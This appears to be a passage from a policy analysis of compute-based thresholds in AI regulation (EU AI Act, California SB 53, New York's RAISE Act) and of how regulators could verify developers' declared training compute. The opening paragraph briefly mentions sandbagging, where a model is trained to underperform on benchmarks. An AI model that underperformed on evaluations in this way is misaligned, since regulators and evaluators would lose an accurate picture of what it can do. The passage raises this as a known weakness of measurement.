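Benchmark scores come closest to what regulators care about, but they shift with the wording of the questions, and a developer who wants a low score can train the model to underperform, which is known as sandbagging. A model may also fail a test of an ability it has because the tester didn't find the right way to bring it out. Erben and colleagues suggest combining many benchmarks into one score, which would be steadier and somewhat harder to manipulate but still available only after training. Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Erben and colleagues name MMLU and SuperGLUE as candidates, and the leading models have long been close to the top of both.

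Scores therefore make more sense as a second stage than as a replacement for compute thresholds. Compute would determine which developers have to run the tests, and the results would determine what happens next. Hooker's other proposal, an index that combines several measures, could also be used at the second stage, but the choice of weights would be as open to challenge as the 10^25 threshold is now.

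Defining thresholds in effective compute would in principle keep them from going out of date. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better indicator of risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much that two honest experts could disagree about whether the same model exceeds almost any threshold.

The number of users helps show how much harm a model could do by giving bad advice or ceasing to work, which compute doesn't measure. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, which lists the criteria for designating models, a model is already presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But a model can be dangerous with a single user, or with none outside the company that built it. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can count its users. Heim and Koessler would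 combine the number of users with compute to make sure of catching the most widely used models.

A threshold for training cost would be easier for the public to understand than one in FLOP. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million, based on an estimate by Sastry and colleagues. At $2 per H100-hour, the same operations would cost nearly $14 million, so the conversion is uncertain by about a factor of two. The total would also depend on whether salaries and failed experiments are included. The threshold would need regular adjustment as hardware gets cheaper. The JRC study finds a cost threshold workable but with little advantage over counting operations.

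A threshold based on research spending would apply to the company instead of the model. Final training runs make up only a small part of that spending, so the threshold would have caught OpenAI in 2025 whether or not GPT-5 set a record for training compute. It would also cover models that a company keeps for internal use. But companies have a lot of freedom in what they count as research, and private ones don't have to publish the figure. Regulators also couldn't use the threshold to identify which of a company's models to examine.

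### Why US states added revenue

California and New York combine a compute threshold with a revenue test so that small companies don't face the heaviest duties. As hardware gets cheaper, more developers will be able to reach a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations every year. The revenue test keeps the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them, even if legislatures never update the compute figure. The compute threshold is still needed to limit the laws to companies that build frontier models, because a revenue test alone would also cover every large bank and supermarket chain.

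Revenue is also easier to establish than the cost of a training run, since companies already calculate it for their accounts and taxes. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that relied on $100 million in compute costs. The final version uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California, so developers can apply the same test in both states.

In the EU, a model can qualify either by its compute or by designation, so each route can catch models the other misses. In California, the heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests, so falling short on either is enough to avoid them. The most obvious gap is a well-funded company that could train a model well above 10^26 operations without any revenue. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

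SB 53's lower tier closes part of this gap. Any developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The requirements for a published safety framework and related risk assessments apply only to large developers. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider every year whether the law's definitions need to change, but it can only make recommendations, so the legislature would still have to vote on any new figure.

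## Can a regulator check a developer's compute figure?

Regulators in the EU, the US and the UK rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that none of the three has an independent technical way to check them. Confirming the figure for a declared model mostly involves paperwork. Finding an undeclared run is harder, because the regulator has to know where the large clusters are and who is using them.

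### Confirming a declared figure

The JRC study by Erben and colleagues proposes that developers report two compute estimates, one based on the model's design and one based on the hardware. These normally agree within about a factor of two, so the study proposes that regulators treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance and ask for the inputs behind the estimates.

A gap that large can still be an honest mistake. Anyone who used DeepSeek-V3's total parameters instead of its active ones would overstate its compute eighteenfold and fail the test. Smaller gaps can also matter a great deal near a threshold. Estimates of 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP would pass the tenfold test, and their geometric mean is 8.9 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. A regulator would do better to ask about any gap above twofold when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

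As Erben and colleagues acknowledge, comparing the estimates can't expose fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs for both. Information supplied before training helps somewhat. They suggest that a notification sent shortly before training should include the chips for each phase, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest planned duration. A plan to run 16,000 H100s for 60 to 90 days, at the speed of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, implies 3.3 to 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that later reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have to explain what happened to the rest of the chip time.

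The AI Act also makes developers document the energy that a model consumed, which regulators can use to estimate compute a third way. Suppose a developer reports 26 gigawatt-hours for a run on H100s. If each chip draws 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, the run took 20.8 million chip-hours, or 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP at Llama's speed. If the reported energy covers only the chips, at 0.7 kilowatts each, the estimate rises to 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This method is too rough to settle a case near a threshold, but it would be enough to detect a tenfold understatement.

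### What cloud companies already know

Cloud companies have better evidence of compute use, because they bill their customers for it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper Heim co-wrote, sorts their records by type. Billing records list the chips a customer rented and the hours of use, and customers can hardly alter them. Most companies also monitor power use and the traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip is. The companies normally can't inspect a customer's code, data or training settings.

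These records give an upper bound on the size of a run. A customer that rented 16,000 H100s for 90 days could have performed 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at the peak rate, or 4.9 × 10^25 at 40 per cent utilisation. The lower figure is enough to train one model far above the EU's threshold or five just below it. A regulator would also need records from every provider a developer uses, since each provider's records cover only its own machines.

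Power and traffic patterns can help distinguish training from other work. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites classifiers that recognised AI workloads of ten designs with 95 per cent accuracy, but it warns that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high in practice. Suppose a company checks 1,000 large jobs, ten of them reportable training runs, and misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It would correctly flag nine or ten of the reportable runs, but it would also flag about 50 jobs that are not reportable.

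Cloud records are also less convincing when the developer and the cloud company are closely linked. Google, for instance, trains its models on its own chips.

The legal problems are harder than the technical ones. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help or have to enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to prove compliance. A dishonest developer wouldn't volunteer, but if most others did, its refusal would at least attract attention.

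### Finding a run that nobody declared

Banks already have to identify their customers to prevent money laundering, and cloud companies could do the same for anyone who rents a lot of compute. In one proposal that Ansari describes, the cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at data or code. At the speed of Llama's training, 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100-hours, so a warning at half that amount would come at about 3.5 million. The warnings would identify customers that could have trained a large model, and the regulator would then have to find out whether they did.

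A register of large clusters would cover companies that own their chips. The revoked US executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak rate above 10^20 FLOP/s, which takes 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format. Meta's cluster of 24,000 H100s was well below that, but Meta used it to train a Llama model with nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. About 3,200 H100s can reach the EU's threshold in 90 days, so a register would have to include much smaller clusters to be useful to the EU.

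The EU has the beginnings of such a register. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 400 H100s, must report their energy performance. The reports cover power and data traffic but apparently not the type of chip. Public announcements and chip makers' sales records could fill some of the gaps. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 per cent. It searched only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more.

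Satellite images can reveal large sites that no register lists, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable if nobody has hidden them, and that detection gets sharply worse below that size. In the underlying study, a classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, so satellite images are better suited to that threshold than to the EU's lower one. The images also don't show what the chips inside are doing.

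A power meter at the site can provide some of that information. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which gives the site's power draw a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a method that detected at least 96 per cent of training runs in simulated data, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, when the operator wasn't hiding anything. Real sites may be messier. Each test covered five minutes, so a site doing no training would set off about three false alarms a day, and a regulator would have to combine many readings. Other machinery can also produce this rhythm, and the method doesn't measure the size of the run.

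Employees may know far more than any sensor can detect. An engineer with access to the training logs could reveal an undeclared run and its exact chip-hours, while someone on another team might only suspect one. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has set up an anonymous inbox for staff and contractors, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. The office can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are. Such reports may well be the cheapest way to find a hidden run, but a regulator can't count on receiving one.

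### Models that perform too well

Erben and colleagues also suggest that regulators estimate compute from benchmark scores, as outside analysts do for closed models. A high score with a low declared figure is a reason to ask questions. The regulator could use this method to spot-check models that are supposedly far below the threshold.

Better algorithms raise scores just as hidden compute does, which makes a declared figure hard to check from scores. Suppose a 2026 model scores as well as a 2024 model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and its developer declares 5 × 10^24. If methods have improved threefold a year, that score should now take about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the declaration looks plausible. But the 2024 study of language models put the rate at between 1.8- and 6.3-fold a year, so the score could take from 1.0 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, and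 after four years it would be 150 times.

A regulator can limit this by comparing new models with recent ones whose compute it has already checked. A developer with unusually good methods, or one that trained on a stronger model's outputs, can still get a high score with little compute. An unexpectedly high score is therefore a reason to request documents, but it is weak evidence that the developer's declaration is false.

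### Secrets and legal powers

These checks differ in how much they reveal about a developer and in what the law has to allow:

| Check | Confidential information exposed | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two estimates and energy use | Model size, amount of training data, chip-hours | The AI Act's existing power to request documents |
| Cloud records | Size and timing of a customer's jobs | Duties on cloud companies, often abroad, or the developer's consent |
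| Customer identification | Owners, finances and purposes of large customers | Duties on cloud companies |
| Cluster register | Location and ownership of large clusters | Reporting duties for owners and chip sellers |
| Satellite images | Little beyond the outside of a building | None for commercial images |
| Power meter | When a site is training | Access to the site, by law or agreement |
| Whistleblowers | Potentially anything an employee knows | Protection from retaliation, which EU law provides |
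| Performance tests | Nothing, if the model is public | None, unless the developer restricts access |

Ansari passes on a warning that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a chip register. That is a reason to limit who can see the register, and perhaps to collect no more detail than the threshold requires.

### Which hardware checks are ready?

In a study published in April 2026, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to use. Ansari considers some deployable now, including cloud records, workload classification where customers cooperate, coarse power monitoring and physical inspections. Customer identification, chip registers and software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays need some engineering but no fundamental research. None of these mechanisms directly counts the operations that went into a model.

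The mechanisms that might let a regulator check a developer's compute figure still require research. An H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and they offer little protection against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If the firms started today, it would be widespread by mid-2032 at the earliest.

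Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can confirm what ran there without revealing the model or its data. According to Ansari, current versions on AI chips don't support jobs that run on several chips at once, and the Llama run used 16,000 chips.

Cryptographic proof of training would let a developer show which computation produced a model. The developer saves snapshots during training, and a checker repeats small parts of the training to confirm that the results match the snapshots. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested a related method on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest of these.

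Such proofs would also help to find undeclared runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists them as a research priority, because accounting for most of a cluster's work limits the size of any other model it could have trained. If a cluster could perform at most 10^26 FLOP in a year and its owner proved how 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP were used, the remaining 5 × 10^24 would be too little to train an undeclared model above 10^25 FLOP.

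With sensors outside the chip, a regulator doesn't have to trust the chip's built-in electronics. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compares the current that a chip draws with a recording of permitted work. This method is still experimental, and it depends on the recording being genuine.

### What do developers disclose today?

The leading developers disclose little publicly. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, of the companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. The researchers cite Meta's Llama 3 paper as an example of the documentation a regulator needs, though even that paper lacks full details of the training data and the timeline.

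Regulators receive more information than the public does. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission's AI Office has been receiving information from developers and holding technical discussions with them since 2025. These discussions are private, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the AI Office has ever disputed a compute figure.

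The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better with Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, which reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had been sent requests. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring, and the other concerned copyright and summaries of training data. Neither list includes training compute, so the requests are not evidence that the AI Office has contested any developer's compute figure, or that it has accepted them all.

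The AI Office can now fine a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information, which makes a false compute figure riskier even without a technical check. But its staff is small for the work. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 employees work on AI safety. If about 65 models are now above 10^25 FLOP, as the forecast for the end of 2026 implies, the office has fewer than one safety employee per model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.
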